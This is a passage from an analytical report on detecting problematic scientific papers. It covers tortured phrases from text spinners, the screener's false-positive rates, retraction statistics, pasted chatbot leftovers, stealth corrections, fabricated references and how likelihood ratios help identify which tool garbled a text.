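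Inconsistent wording also suggests a spinner rather than an author's mistake. An author who wrongly believes that heavy metals are called "substantial metals" will probably write it that way throughout, but a spinner that picks synonyms at random will vary the wording. One retracted paper on predicting autism used both "arbitrary timberland" and "irregular woodland" for "random forest".

The number of phrases also matters. In The Transmitter's *Publisher retracts autism paper after spotting ‘tortured phrases’*, Cabanac says that one awkward phrase may be a coincidence or reflect difficulty with English. He counted 25 in the autism paper. According to the retraction notice, the authors gave no reasonable explanation for them.

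Some defences make things worse for the author. According to Retraction Watch, authors have told Cabanac that changing the terms is an effective way of "minimizing direct textual matches with existing literature". They present this as a way to avoid accidental plagiarism, but they are admitting what investigators suspect, that they changed the wording to get a lower score from a plagiarism checker. Rewording is also a poor way to avoid plagiarism, since a copied argument is still copied in different words.

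Mistaken suspicion would fall more heavily on some authors than on others. *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* warns that using an author's country as a sign of fakery could discriminate against honest researchers from that country. A phrase search doesn't use country, but it will have the same effect if authors in some countries rely more on translation software.

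### When the text is spun but the results may be sound

Cabanac and colleagues believed that some authors used rewritten text to pad their manuscripts. A researcher could run a real experiment, copy the introduction from another paper and spin it to hide the copying. The tortured phrases would then be good evidence of plagiarism but weak evidence about whether the experiment was real. A publisher could still have grounds to retract the paper.

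Spinning can also make the results impossible to check. A 2022 paper on detecting plaque in coronary arteries stated that "treatment of weakness" would reduce costs while "diminishing dreariness and mortality". Retraction Watch worked out that "dreariness" meant "morbidity", or illness, but could only guess that "weakness" meant anaemia. Even properly done work is of little use if readers can't tell which condition the authors mean.

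Cabanac argues that authors who let software write "corrosive" for "acid" have shown too little respect for scientific procedure to be trusted. Carelessness about wording probably goes along with carelessness about data, but nobody has measured how often. An editor has good reason to ask for the data behind such a paper, but the phrase alone does not justify claiming that the data are false.

### False alarms among 130 million papers

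Even a very accurate search will produce many false alarms if it covers enough honest papers. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that 30,000 of the 130 million articles in Dimensions are spun, and that the search finds 80% of them. It then flags 24,000 spun papers and misses 6,000. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate among the other 129,970,000:

| False-positive rate | Spun papers flagged | False alarms | Precision |
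|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 24,000 | 129,970 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 24,000 | 12,997 | 65% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 24,000 | 1,300 | 95% |

Even with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, about one flagged author in three would be innocent. At 1 in 100,000, about one in 20 would be.

Nobody seems to have published a per-paper false-positive rate for the screener based on a random sample. The 98% precision that Hautemulle reported in 2022 applies to an older list of 550 phrases and a threshold of two. The recall and precision figures for finding new phrases and tortured abbreviations are for individual expressions, in collections where researchers had gathered many of them.

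The number of papers on the screener's list sets an upper limit on its false-positive rate. The September 2026 table covers more than 26,000 flagged papers. If all of them were false alarms, the false-positive rate would still be only about 1 in 5,000. So when a publisher or tool maker announces a rate well below 0.1%, readers learn very little about whether the accusations are right.

Measuring the real rate would not be especially hard. Someone could pick 300 flagged papers at random and ask specialists in each field whether the text is spun. If 15 were false alarms, the share of false alarms would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. Five percent of 26,000 is 1,300 papers, which is a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000.

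The sample would have to come from the screener's own list, because precision can vary greatly between collections. Seek & Blastn, another detector on the screener's website, looks for wrongly described DNA and RNA sequences in biomedical papers. *Semi-automated fact-checking of nucleotide sequence reagents in biomedical research publications* reports that the detector was right about 38 of the 39 papers it flagged in one collection, a precision of 97.4%, but only 31 of the 79 it flagged in another, or 39.2%.

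Manual analysis found errors in 39 of the 155 papers in the second collection. The tool flagged 79.5% of those 39, almost the same recall as in the example above, but it also wrongly flagged 48 of the other 116. Someone who had seen only the first collection would have greatly overestimated the tool's accuracy.

### Why five phrases are better than one

About 620,000 articles match at least one fingerprint, as estimated from the screener's display threshold. If only 30,000 articles are spun, fewer than 5% of the matching articles are spun, even if the search found every spun paper. Requiring five phrases removes most of the false alarms and will usually still flag a heavily spun paper.

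Swart, Fraisier-Vannier and Cabanac, in *Tortured Phrases as a Sign of Possible Misconduct in Proceedings*, studied the papers from one engineering conference. The screener had flagged 260 of its 324 papers, with an average of 11 tortured phrases each. If the number of listed phrases in heavily spun papers follows a Poisson distribution with this average, the standard model for counts of independent events, 98% of such papers have at least five. If lightly spun papers average three, only 18% of them have at least five under the same model.

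Honest papers can reach five as well, because matches in the same paper often have a common cause:

- **One wrong word can spoil several terms.** A translator that always renders "acid" as "corrosive" will turn "amino acid" and "nucleic acid" into two different tortured phrases. If it also renders "error" as "blunder", it adds "blunder rate" and "mean square blunder". That makes four phrases from two mistakes.
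- **Fingerprints can overlap.** If the list contains both "profound neural organization" and "neural organization", one garbled term can match twice.
- **A whole specialty may use the listed words**, as neuroscientists do when they write about "brain organization" and "neural organization".

Even a small group of such papers can produce many false alarms. Suppose one honest paper in 10,000 comes from a specialty where several listed phrases are normal, and that these papers average three matches. Dimensions would contain about 13,000 of them. By the same calculation as for lightly spun papers, 18% would reach five matches, giving about 2,400 false alarms. With 24,000 correct flags, precision would be 91%. These numbers are invented too, but a calculation that treated every match as an independent accident would have given almost no false alarms.

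A reader checking a flagged paper should therefore look at how much the phrases differ. "Amino corrosive", "arbitrary timberland" and "Glove Romney" in the same paper would be much stronger evidence than three terms containing "corrosive". The screener counts phrases without weighing them this way, apart from letting through papers with one obvious phrase.

### What retractions confirm

When a publisher investigates a flagged paper and retracts it, someone outside the screener's team has agreed that the paper is bad. IOP Publishing, which belongs to Britain's Institute of Physics, has investigated and retracted flagged papers on a large scale, but it did not always cite tortured phrases as the reason.

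In February 2022, IOP retracted 350 papers from two conference proceedings. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts 350 papers at once* (2022) credits the discovery to the work on tortured phrases by Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov. IOP explained that it had found "systematic manipulation of the publication process" and considerable citation manipulation. That September, it announced almost 500 retractions. According to Times Higher Education, suspicious phrases had led people to flag many of these papers for plagiarism and citation manipulation.

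These cases support the screener because the publisher found other misconduct in places where the phrases were common. They do not show that every retracted paper contained tortured phrases. The screener's table lists 438 flagged IOP papers, fewer than IOP retracted in September 2022 alone, so some of the retracted papers cannot be on it.

The retractions that Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 are tied more closely to the phrases. IOP acted after the screening had turned up expressions such as "savvy lattices" for "smart grids". The report puts the total at nearly 100, but its breakdown adds up to only 80:

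- 29 from *Journal of Physics: Conference Series*
- 8 from *Conference Series: Earth and Environmental Science*
- 43 from *Conference Series: Materials Science and Engineering*

These retractions confirm that the phrases were there and that IOP found them unacceptable. They are less useful as an independent check of the screening, because the same phrases prompted the investigation.

Retraction rates differ enormously between publishers, as the Problematic Paper Screener's figures for 21 September 2026 show:

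| Publisher | Flagged papers | Retracted | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PLOS | 98 | 89 | 91% |
| Hindawi | 857 | 759 | 89% |
| IOP Publishing | 438 | 335 | 76% |
| IEEE | 8,815 | 4,050 | 46% |
| Springer Nature | 5,515 | 1,404 | 25% |
| Taylor & Francis | 1,450 | 109 | 8% |
| AIP Publishing | 980 | 12 | 1% |

The retraction rates in the last column seem to vary more with publishers' willingness to investigate than with the screener's mistakes, so they don't measure its precision. The screener uses the same list for PLOS and AIP, and it is unlikely to be right 91% of the time for PLOS and 1% for AIP. Springer Nature has retracted 194 of 206 flagged papers in the journal *Multimedia Tools and Applications* but only 8 of 724 in the book series *Lecture Notes in Networks and Systems*. Some publishers also fail to update the shared records from which the screener counts retractions, so their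 rates look lower than they are.

The overall share of flagged papers that have been retracted has also risen quickly. In 2023, 644 of more than 12,000 had been retracted, or about 5%. By early 2025, about 2,900 of 18,000 had been, or 16%. The publishers in the September 2026 table had retracted about 35% of their flagged papers. The rise came from publishers working through a backlog, since the screener's precision can't have increased sevenfold in three years.

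The conference that Swart and colleagues studied is an extreme example of why a missing publisher warning is poor evidence of a false alarm. As of February 2025, its publisher, IEEE, had put a formal warning on only 15 of the 260 flagged papers. These 15 had an average of four tortured phrases, while the papers with more had no warning. By September 2026, the screener's table listed all the flagged papers from this conference as retracted. The table includes 418 of them, more than the 324 papers Swart and colleagues had counted in the whole conference, so the two sources must define the collection differently.

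Retractions are also biased in the other direction, because investigators mostly look at papers that someone has flagged. A bad paper with tortured phrases is therefore more likely to be caught than an equally bad paper without them. This means retractions don't show how many spun papers the screener misses, and they can make the phrases look more informative than they are. Suppose IOP investigated 100 flagged papers from one conference and retracted 76. If it then investigated 100 unflagged papers from the same conference and retracted 70, the phrases would have been useful mainly for finding a bad conference. If it retracted only 5, the phrases would have been a good guide to individual papers.

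## What pasted chatbot replies reveal

A chatbot leftover is more direct evidence of machine-generated text than a tortured phrase, which is evidence of a spinner only because a human author is so unlikely to write it. The leftover words make no sense coming from a paper's authors. "An AI language model" describes the chatbot, "Regenerate response" is a button label that someone copied by accident, and "Certainly, here is" answers a request that appears nowhere in the paper.

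One published case report describes a four-month-old girl whose portal vein and hepatic artery were injured during treatment. Its summary breaks off mid-sentence and continues with a chatbot's apology for having no access to patient-specific data. Authors accused over tortured phrases often blame regional style or poor English, but neither can explain a chatbot's apology.

It is much harder to tell how much of the paper the chatbot wrote. Some leftovers hint at what the user asked for. Scientific American mentions a paper in *Surfaces and Interfaces* that contains the words "certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic", so the user had evidently asked for an introduction. "Regenerate response" gives no such hint. After it turned up in a medical paper in *Toxins*, the authors explained that they had used ChatGPT to edit the English of some newly added passages and had forgotten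 to delete the label. That may well be true, but the label would look the same if ChatGPT had written the whole paper.

A leftover phrase also doesn't show whether the findings are real. The girl in the case report may have existed, and her doctors may have treated her as described. The journal removed the report, but stated in its notice that the use of generative AI, though a breach of policy, was not the reason.

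A leftover phrase sometimes exposes more serious problems. A *PLOS One* article on blended learning, which combines online and classroom teaching, had "regenerate response" in its reference list. This prompted a check of the whole list, and 18 of the 76 references appear not to exist. They might still be unnoticed if the authors had deleted the phrase.

### The Academ-AI collection

Retraction Watch's *Papers and peer reviews with evidence of ChatGPT writing* is a public list of such cases, based on a search strategy that Cabanac developed. Retraction Watch said at one point that the list contained nearly 100 papers. The list refers readers to Academ-AI, a larger collection in which Alex Glynn documents suspected undeclared use of AI in academic publications.

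Glynn searched Google Scholar for phrases typical of chatbots and decided by hand which matches to include. A collection of undeclared use has to leave out papers whose authors acknowledge the chatbot, as well as papers about chatbots that quote these phrases. Glynn's first analysis covered 500 examples, and a revised version covers 768. The percentages below come from the first version:

| Feature of the text | Share of the first 500 examples |
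|---|---:|
| The chatbot refers to itself as "I" or "my" | 55.2% |
| A mention of when its knowledge ends | 49.0% |
| "Certainly, here is" or similar | 31.8% |
| Advice to consult newer or more authoritative sources | 20.6% |
| Addressing the user as "you" | 13.8% |
| "Regenerate response" | 11.6% |
| The chatbot calls itself a language model | 8.6% |
| A warning that it has no access to certain data | 8.6% |

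The shares add up to 199%, so the average example has about two of the eight features. These features often come from the same sentence. The apology in the case report, for instance, contains three: "I", a warning about missing data and the words "AI language model".

These percentages describe the papers Glynn found, which may not resemble chatbot-written papers in general. A search for "last knowledge update", for example, will return papers that mention a knowledge cutoff. Some features are also stronger evidence than others. A statement that the writer is a language model needs hardly any support from the surrounding text, but "I" and "you" do need it, because a personal essay may also use "I" and address the reader as "you".

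### Which journals let the phrases through

Most publishers allow authors to use a chatbot for writing, but many require them to declare it, and few do. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* puts the share of papers with a declaration at 0.1% and suggests that authors may fear stricter scrutiny or damage to their reputation. IEEE requires authors to disclose AI-generated content in the acknowledgments, and Wiley wants a detailed description, normally in the methods section, but IOP only encouraged transparency when Glynn collected these policies in 2024. The same leftover phrase could therefore break IEEE's rules but not IOP's.

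About one in five of the first 500 examples came from a major publisher with an explicit policy against undeclared AI text. Individual cases appeared in journals from Elsevier, Springer, Sage, MDPI, PLOS, and Taylor & Francis.

Glynn also compared the journals in the collection with others in two large directories. They were more likely to charge authors a publication fee, and their fees were higher. Their articles were also cited more, with a median of 2.98 citations per document against 1.19 for other journals. Glynn found the same pattern for fees and citations in the revised version, which has 768 examples. Glynn finds this paradoxical because these journals should have the money and expertise to catch such mistakes.

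Journal size may partly explain why the journals in the collection look expensive and influential. Suppose one paper in 2,000 contains a leftover, whatever the journal. A journal that publishes 4,000 papers a year will have about two a year and will almost certainly enter the collection within a few years, while a journal that publishes 40 will have about one every 50 years. If large journals tend to charge more and attract more citations, the collection will contain a disproportionate number of expensive, influential journals even if their editors are no more careless than others. Comparing journals by leftovers per 1,000 papers would be fairer.

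### Papers dated before ChatGPT

Of the first 500 examples, 34 (6.8%) had a stated publication date before 2022. Most papers dated 2022 are also suspicious, because ChatGPT wasn't released until November of that year.

A paper's publication date may be wrong because a journal can put a new paper into an old issue or a database can record the wrong year. Some leftover phrases make this easy to check. If a paper dated 2019 mentions a knowledge update in September 2021, somebody must have written or changed the text after the stated date.

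A search for leftover chatbot phrases may return false matches. A biologist could conceivably write "regenerate response" about the regrowth of tissue, and a human author could write "certainly, here is" in an informal article.

Glynn kept the 34 papers in the collection, calculated the shares out of all 500, and described the examples as suspected rather than proven cases. This is defensible for a list readers can check, but it leaves the totals somewhat uncertain.

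By a rough calculation, false matches could make up about 9% of the collection. This assumes that all 34 were false matches, that human authors have always produced them at the same rate, and that a quarter of the papers in Google Scholar date from 2022 or later. The newer papers would then contain about 11 more, for a total of 45. The real share could be higher if Glynn was more willing to accept a doubtful phrase in a recent paper, but hundreds of convincing examples would remain.

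### Few corrections, some of them silent

Publishers had acted on only 15 of the first 500 examples, or 3.0%. They retracted six papers, formally corrected five, and changed five without any notice. One paper is counted in both of the last two groups because it was changed without notice and later formally corrected. The revised version also describes the corrected share as extremely small.

The median delay was 50 days for a retraction and 120 days for a correction. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

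Only one of the five formal corrections brought the original article into line with the publisher's policy. *Annals of Medicine and Surgery* published an erratum for a review of a COVID-19 treatment but left the sentence about the chatbot's last knowledge update in the article. A correction in a Sage journal stated that the acknowledgements now disclosed the use of ChatGPT, but Glynn found no such disclosure in the article.

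A stealth correction is a change that a publisher makes after publication without a notice. Glynn's first 500 examples included five, all involving "regenerate response", which is easy to delete because the surrounding sentence stays intact. The phrase occurred in 58 of the 500 examples, so publishers had silently removed it from about one in 12 of those 58. Investigators know of these five only because somebody recorded the phrase before the publisher deleted it.

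The first entry on Retraction Watch's list is a 2023 paper about students' responses to e-learning. Cabanac reported on PubPeer that it contained the phrase "regenerate response." The journal then deleted the phrase and added a statement that the authors had used AI only for proofreading. By November 2024 that statement was gone too. A reader who opened the article then would have found no sign of a chatbot and might have concluded that the list was wrong.

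Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity*, added 32 stealth corrections to the 131 they already knew of. Glynn and Cabanac are on the team. The new cases fall into four groups:

- 19 changes to the record of the editorial process
- 8 changes to the content, such as text or figures
- 4 changes to additional information, such as funding or ethics statements
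- 1 change to author information

Most of these stealth corrections have nothing to do with chatbots. MDPI made all 19 changes to the editorial record. In 16 of them, it moved articles out of special issues whose editors were among the authors. MDPI disputes that this counts as a stealth correction. Elsevier's three cases involved replaced images. It had stated that it does not correct articles without a formal notice, but it did not retract these articles until 4 to 12 months after somebody noticed the silent change.

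The update therefore gives good evidence that large publishers alter papers silently, but it can't show how many chatbot phrases they have removed. Aquarius and colleagues found their cases by asking other investigators and by searching PubPeer for words such as "stealth" and "no erratum", which misses any phrase that a publisher removed before anyone commented on it. The researchers recommend that publishers log every change publicly. Until that happens, investigators need to save a copy of the page when they find a leftover phrase.

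### Why most chatbot text leaves no phrase

An author who proofreads lightly will delete "Certainly, here is" and keep everything after it, including any invented facts. In *Almost Nobody Is Using ChatGPT to Write Academic Science Papers (Yet)*, Desaire, Isom and Hua (2024) looked for chatbot style in 19,000 introductions without obvious leftovers. They estimated that ChatGPT had written or heavily edited 1% to 3% of them. That would be 190 to 570 introductions in ten MDPI journals, compared with the 500 examples Glynn first collected from the whole literature. A search for leftovers must therefore find only a very small fraction of the papers that chatbots wrote or heavily edited.

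Readers are poor at spotting machine-generated text that lacks these phrases. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers reading medical abstracts missed a third of those written by ChatGPT and wrongly attributed 14% of the human-written ones to AI.

Recall is probably falling, too. "Regenerate response" was a label in early versions of ChatGPT, so authors using later versions cannot copy it by accident. There is less reason for a chatbot to mention its knowledge cutoff when it can search the web. And if a program writes directly into the manuscript file, the author has no reply to copy and no greeting to delete.

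Publicizing the phrases makes this worse. Glynn warns that once they are well known, dishonest authors will find it easier to disguise chatbot text than to check whether it is true. Publishers that search submissions for the phrases can also make it worse if they only ask authors to remove them.

The collection has still kept growing. Rock-Torcivia reports a total of 1,054 examples in May 2026 for what appears to be Academ-AI, although the article names Cabanac as the compiler. The collection can grow even if recall is falling, because far more authors may now be using chatbots and people keep finding leftovers in older papers.

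### Fabricated references

An invented reference is harder to remove than a greeting because it looks like any other entry in the list, and an author has to look it up to discover that the paper doesn't exist. Checking software can look up millions of references, including those in papers that contain no suspicious phrases.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked the references in nearly 2.5 million papers indexed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and published the results as a letter to *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, they verified 97.1 million references and classified 4,406, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

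The share of affected papers thus rose about tenfold. Topaz and colleagues report a twelvefold increase, presumably because they counted references instead of papers. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading.

The timing makes chatbots the likely cause of the fake references, but a single fake reference is weaker evidence that a chatbot wrote the text than the phrase "as an AI language model". A person can invent a reference, or copy one from another paper without looking it up. An author may also have asked a chatbot only for a reading list and written the text without its help.

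False positives are possible because real references contain mistakes. An author may shorten a title, misspell a name or give the wrong journal, and a database search then finds nothing. Topaz and colleagues used AI to separate such slips from fabrications and validated the approach on 500 records. Ella Flemyng is responsible for research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. She objects that the letter by Topaz and colleagues gives too little detail about the method.

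The value of the 500 records depends on how the team chose them. If the AI had labelled all of them as fabricated, and every label was right, precision would very probably be above 99%. If the team drew them at random from the 97.1 million, they would probably include no fabricated references, since the team found only about one in 22,000. The test would then provide almost no evidence about precision.

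The 2023 figures offer another check. If every paper flagged for that year was a false alarm, and honest authors make such mistakes at a steady rate, false alarms would affect 35 in every 100,000 papers. In early 2026, 361 in every 100,000 papers were flagged, so about 90% of them would still be real cases. That estimate would be too high if recent papers cite more work that the databases have not yet indexed.

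The search also misses many fabrications. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article argues that the team left out about 25 million references because they had no working identifier, and that these probably include the most blatant fakes. The reader found over 300 suspicious articles by searching for references that list both "Doe J" and "Smith J" as authors. Both are common placeholder names, so searching for them is much like searching for a tortured phrase. Nobody has checked all the articles, and some real authors are called Smith and Doe.

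A fabricated reference can affect a paper's findings more than a leftover button label can, depending on what the reference supports. Of the 2,810 papers, 2,564 had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz believes many of these were honest mistakes by authors who hadn't checked a chatbot's output. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated. According to Rock-Torcivia, the flagged papers also include 79 systematic reviews. A systematic review draws its conclusions from the studies it cites, so citing an invented study in one is close to inventing data.

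Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former medical journal editors, want publishers to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because its authors took responsibility for the whole text. Topaz would correct papers where the reference is incidental and retract those where it is central. His proposal seems more proportionate, though editors would have to judge each case.

When Topaz and colleagues checked in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers. They had retracted or corrected 1.6%, but none because of the references. The newest papers were only a few weeks old, but others dated from 2023 to 2025.

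Publishers can act when a case becomes public. In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom by its own editors. Retraction Watch reported that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references cited nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors. Taylor & Francis asked the editors to verify the references and retracted the editorial on 12 November because their answers did not resolve the problem.

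Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, calls fabricated references "low-hanging fruit". He is more worried about chatbot-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly invented. If a chatbot cites a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support, a database lookup won't catch the error, so somebody has to read the paper.

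## Whether a phrase shows which tool wrote the text, and when

The button label "regenerate response" points to ChatGPT. "Arbitrary timberland" is harder to trace. A spinner could have produced it, but so could translation software, a language model told to replace every word, or an author copying from an earlier paper.

A likelihood ratio compares two such explanations. It is the probability of finding the phrase if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the other is true:

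likelihood ratio = P(phrase | tool A) / P(phrase | tool B)

The bar means "given that the author used". Translation, copying or a human mistake can take the place of tool B. If the ratio is 1, the phrase does not favour either explanation. If it is 100, the odds in favour of tool A are 100 times what they were before anyone saw the phrase. The starting odds still matter, because if authors use tool B 100 times as often as tool A, a ratio of 100 only makes the two equally likely.

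### A worked example

Suppose a million papers discuss random forests. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| How the text was made | Papers | Chance of "arbitrary timberland" | Papers with the phrase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spinner A | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| Spinner B | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Machine translation | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Language model told to replace every word | 200 | 5% | 10 |
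| Author without any of these | 988,800 | 1 in a million | 1 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 261 |

The phrase is 200,000 times as likely to appear in text from spinner A as in text from an unaided author, and software garbled the term in 260 of the 261 papers. The phrase is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong with the text.

The phrase is poor evidence that the author used spinner A, which produced only 100 (38%) of the 261 papers containing it. The likelihood ratio between the two spinners is only 2. The phrase is 20 times as likely to appear in a paper from spinner A as in a translated one, but translation accounts for just as many papers with the phrase because 20 times as many authors used it.

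Finding more phrases helps identify the tool only if the tools differ in how likely they are to produce them. If spinner A is twice as likely as spinner B to produce each of ten independent phrases, it is 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely to produce all ten. But some paraphrasing websites run on SpinBot's engine. SpinBot and those sites are equally likely to produce any given phrase, so even a hundred phrases would not show which site the author visited.

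Cabanac and colleagues could not tell whether a rewriting tool or a translator had garbled the logistics paper in which CNN became "Cable News Network", even though they could compare part of it with the original wording. Its section on related work consisted of garbled abstracts from papers in its own reference list. In that section, tweets from four business sectors had become tweets from "four different offices". Elsewhere in the paper, the delivery company UPS appeared as "Uninterruptible Power Supply".

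### The study of *Microprocessors and Microsystems*

The same 2021 study was the first attempt to work out what kind of software produced the phrases. Cabanac and colleagues had found more papers with tortured phrases in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an Elsevier journal, than anywhere else. The journal's median time from submission to acceptance had also fallen, from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021.

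They suspected that authors had misused software based on language models to translate, rewrite or generate text. To test this, they ran a detector on the abstracts of 389 articles that the journal had accepted in less than 30 days. OpenAI had released the detector to recognise the output of GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The detector gives each text a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that a machine generated the text.

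A high score means little unless one knows how other abstracts score, so the team also tested five control sets:

| Abstracts | Number | Score of 0.9 or higher | Score below 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, accepted in under 30 days | 389 | 81.0% | 8.5% |
| The same journal, earlier volumes, slower acceptance | 50 | 16.0% | 78.0% |
| SIAM journals, on similar topics | 50 | 0% | 90.0% |
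| The same SIAM abstracts, translated to Chinese and back | 50 | 20.0% | 56.0% |
| Abstracts from a Chinese journal, translated to English | 50 | 36.0% | 28.0% |
| Random Elsevier articles from 2021 | 139,236 | 3.0% | 89.9% |

SIAM is the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. The team chose its journals as examples of carefully edited English.

These results seemed to support the idea that language models were involved. High scores were 27 times as common among the suspect abstracts as among Elsevier articles in general. Subject matter could not explain the difference, because the SIAM abstracts covered similar topics and none scored 0.9 or higher. Chance was also an unlikely explanation. The margin of error for a set of 50 abstracts is about 23 percentage points either way, and even the translated Chinese abstracts, at 36%, stay well below the suspect ones after allowing for it.

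Translation makes the scores hard to interpret, however. People wrote all 50 SIAM abstracts, but using Google Translate to put them into another language and back raised the share of high scores from 0% to 20%. Of the 404 papers the journal accepted in under 30 days, 394 had authors at institutions in mainland China. Many of these authors may have written in Chinese and translated the result, so the translated Chinese abstracts are the closest comparison.

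The detector is nearly useless for telling whether a single abstract was written by a language model or translated from Chinese. Even if every abstract written by a language model scored 0.9 or higher, a score that high would be only about 2.8 times (1 / 0.36) as likely for a language model's abstract as for a translated one.

The journal as a whole is more informative. If all its authors had only translated their abstracts, about 36% should have scored 0.9 or higher, but 81% did. Something else probably raised the scores, though it need not have been text generation. The authors could have used a worse translation program than Google's, or a spinner.

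None of the five control sets contained spun text, which is the biggest gap in the study. A few passages suggest that rewriting alone can raise the score a lot. One paper on heart valves contained a garbled description of a water-leak detector, copied from an electronics website. The original scored 0.04 and the garbled version 0.88. Two of the abstracts in the logistics paper rose from almost zero to 0.59 and 0.97. The text detector also missed some obvious cases, such as a passage about football robots with "dark coherent regulators", which scored only 0.015.

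Cabanac and colleagues described their findings as hints rather than proof. Their other explanation, based on SpinBot producing the same phrases, has held up better.

### A retraction notice that blamed the wrong tool

Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases* (2026) describes how a publisher named the wrong kind of software. In February 2022, Sage's *Journal of X-Ray Science and Technology* published the coronary-plaque paper that had "dreariness" for "morbidity", "cardiovascular breakdown" for "heart failure" and "outward appearance acknowledgement" for "face recognition".

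Cabanac reported the paper on PubPeer in March 2025, and Sage retracted it in October 2025. According to the retraction notice, tortured phrases can indicate that somebody used a large language model to get copied text past plagiarism checks. Cabanac replied on PubPeer that this was inaccurate and that the phrases come from text spinners. He and his colleagues had reproduced tortured phrases from the paper with SpinBot but had not managed to with language models. In January 2026 Sage corrected the notice, stating that it had "incorrectly cited the origin of tortured phrases".

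Sage's mistake is understandable, given that the study that introduced the term "tortured phrases" had itself suspected language models.

The phrases in the paper support Cabanac's explanation. The paper has "pixel astute investigation" for "pixel-wise analysis", which means analysis one pixel at a time. The software replaced "wise" as if it meant "clever". The paper also has "attractive resonance" for "magnetic resonance", as if "magnetic" described someone's personality. A program that looks up words one at a time will easily make such mistakes, but a language model is much less likely to because it chooses words by their context.

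Retraction Watch also points out that ChatGPT came out nine months after the paper, which rules out ChatGPT but not other language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 dates from 2020, and people outside the company were using it before ChatGPT existed. In May 2022, for example, Neely had it write three sentences about the immune system (*Tortured Phrases and Plagerism*, 2022). The argument that no language model was used therefore depends mostly on the wording of the phrases and on Cabanac's attempts to reproduce them.

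### What a reproduction test can establish

If SpinBot produces a phrase in a test, that proves SpinBot can write it. Martel and colleagues took test sentences from text spun with SpinBot and SpinnerChief, and these sentences contain phrases that readers had also collected from published papers. This overlap is good evidence that the phrases in the papers came from spinners, but it does not show which spinner.

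A failed attempt is harder to interpret because it depends on how hard the investigator tried. Retraction Watch's article does not name the language models Cabanac tested, or give the prompts or the number of attempts. If someone runs a model 100 times and never gets "arbitrary timberland", the model's true rate of producing it could still be as high as about 3%. If SpinBot produces the phrase 20% of the time, the test only establishes a likelihood ratio of at least about 7 in favor of SpinBot. Establishing a ratio of 1,000 would take about 15,000 failed attempts. Testing many phrases from the same paper is an easier way to get strong evidence, provided the model has a fair chance of producing each one.

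The prompt matters even more. Besançon had a language model rewrite the abstract of his essay with a synonym for every word. "Certain visualization concepts" became "specific depiction notions", and "polluted research" became "tainted scholarship". Besançon presents the hard-to-read result as an example of tortured phrases. So a language model can write very similar phrases if a user asks, though its substitutes fit the context better than "pixel astute investigation" does.

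Cabanac could still be right about nearly all published cases, because few people are likely to give a model such an instruction. Suppose one in 100 authors who use a language model asks it to replace every word, and the model then writes "arbitrary timberland" 5% of the time but never does so otherwise. The overall rate for language models is then 0.05%. The rate for a spinner is 20%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 400 in favour of the spinner.

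Maiti and colleagues take the opposite view, treating language models as a source of new tortured phrases. Their experiments do not really test this. In the dataset they used for restoring the original terms, 40% of the examples came from the Problematic Paper Screener, and they made the other 60% by replacing words with synonyms from a thesaurus.

Translation is difficult to test for similar reasons. Neely ran the three sentences about the immune system through Google Translate by many routes, including from English to Polish to Welsh and back. The wording never changed. Another program, SYSTRAN, changed one term on a route through Norwegian and Spanish, from "innate immune system" to "congenetial immune system". Longer routes changed more words but soon produced gibberish.

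A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article translated the article into German and back, and "tortured phrases" became "convoluted language". That makes good translation software an unlikely source of a paper full of tortured phrases, but the test used a single short text in plain English. An author translating from Farsi or Chinese with an older program might get much worse results.

Online tools also change, so someone who tests Google Translate today learns little about the version an author used in 2019. Some tools from that time may no longer exist.

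Most reproduction tests start from a phrase in a published paper and look for a tool that can produce it. Clausse and colleagues instead ran social-science terms through SpinBot and searched the literature for its output. This avoids trying one tool after another until something fits. But they used only SpinBot, so a match does not rule out other tools.

A stronger test would use papers whose source text is known, such as the logistics paper with its rewritten abstracts. An investigator could run the original abstracts many times through several spinners, translators and language models, and check which tool most often makes the same changes as the paper. If SpinBot reproduced 40 of 50 altered words and no other tool reproduced more than 10, that would be good evidence that SpinBot, or another tool with the same engine, rewrote the abstracts.

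### How dates narrow down the tools

Dates can rule out a tool, however well its output matches a phrase, because text written before the tool existed cannot have come from it.

Publication dates are most useful for ruling out new tools in old papers. If a paper was published in February 2022, its authors finished writing before ChatGPT existed, unless someone changed the text later. A 2023 publication date is less helpful, because the authors could have used a spinner or a chatbot, and many probably wrote their papers before ChatGPT came out. The submission date is better, if the journal gives one and it is accurate.

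Dates rarely rule out spinners. The Internet Archive has a copy of SpinBot's website from January 2011, so the tool was already available when every paper in the study of *Microprocessors and Microsystems* was written. SpinBot is therefore a possible source, but its availability is not evidence that anyone used it.

Several things can make the date of a paper misleading:

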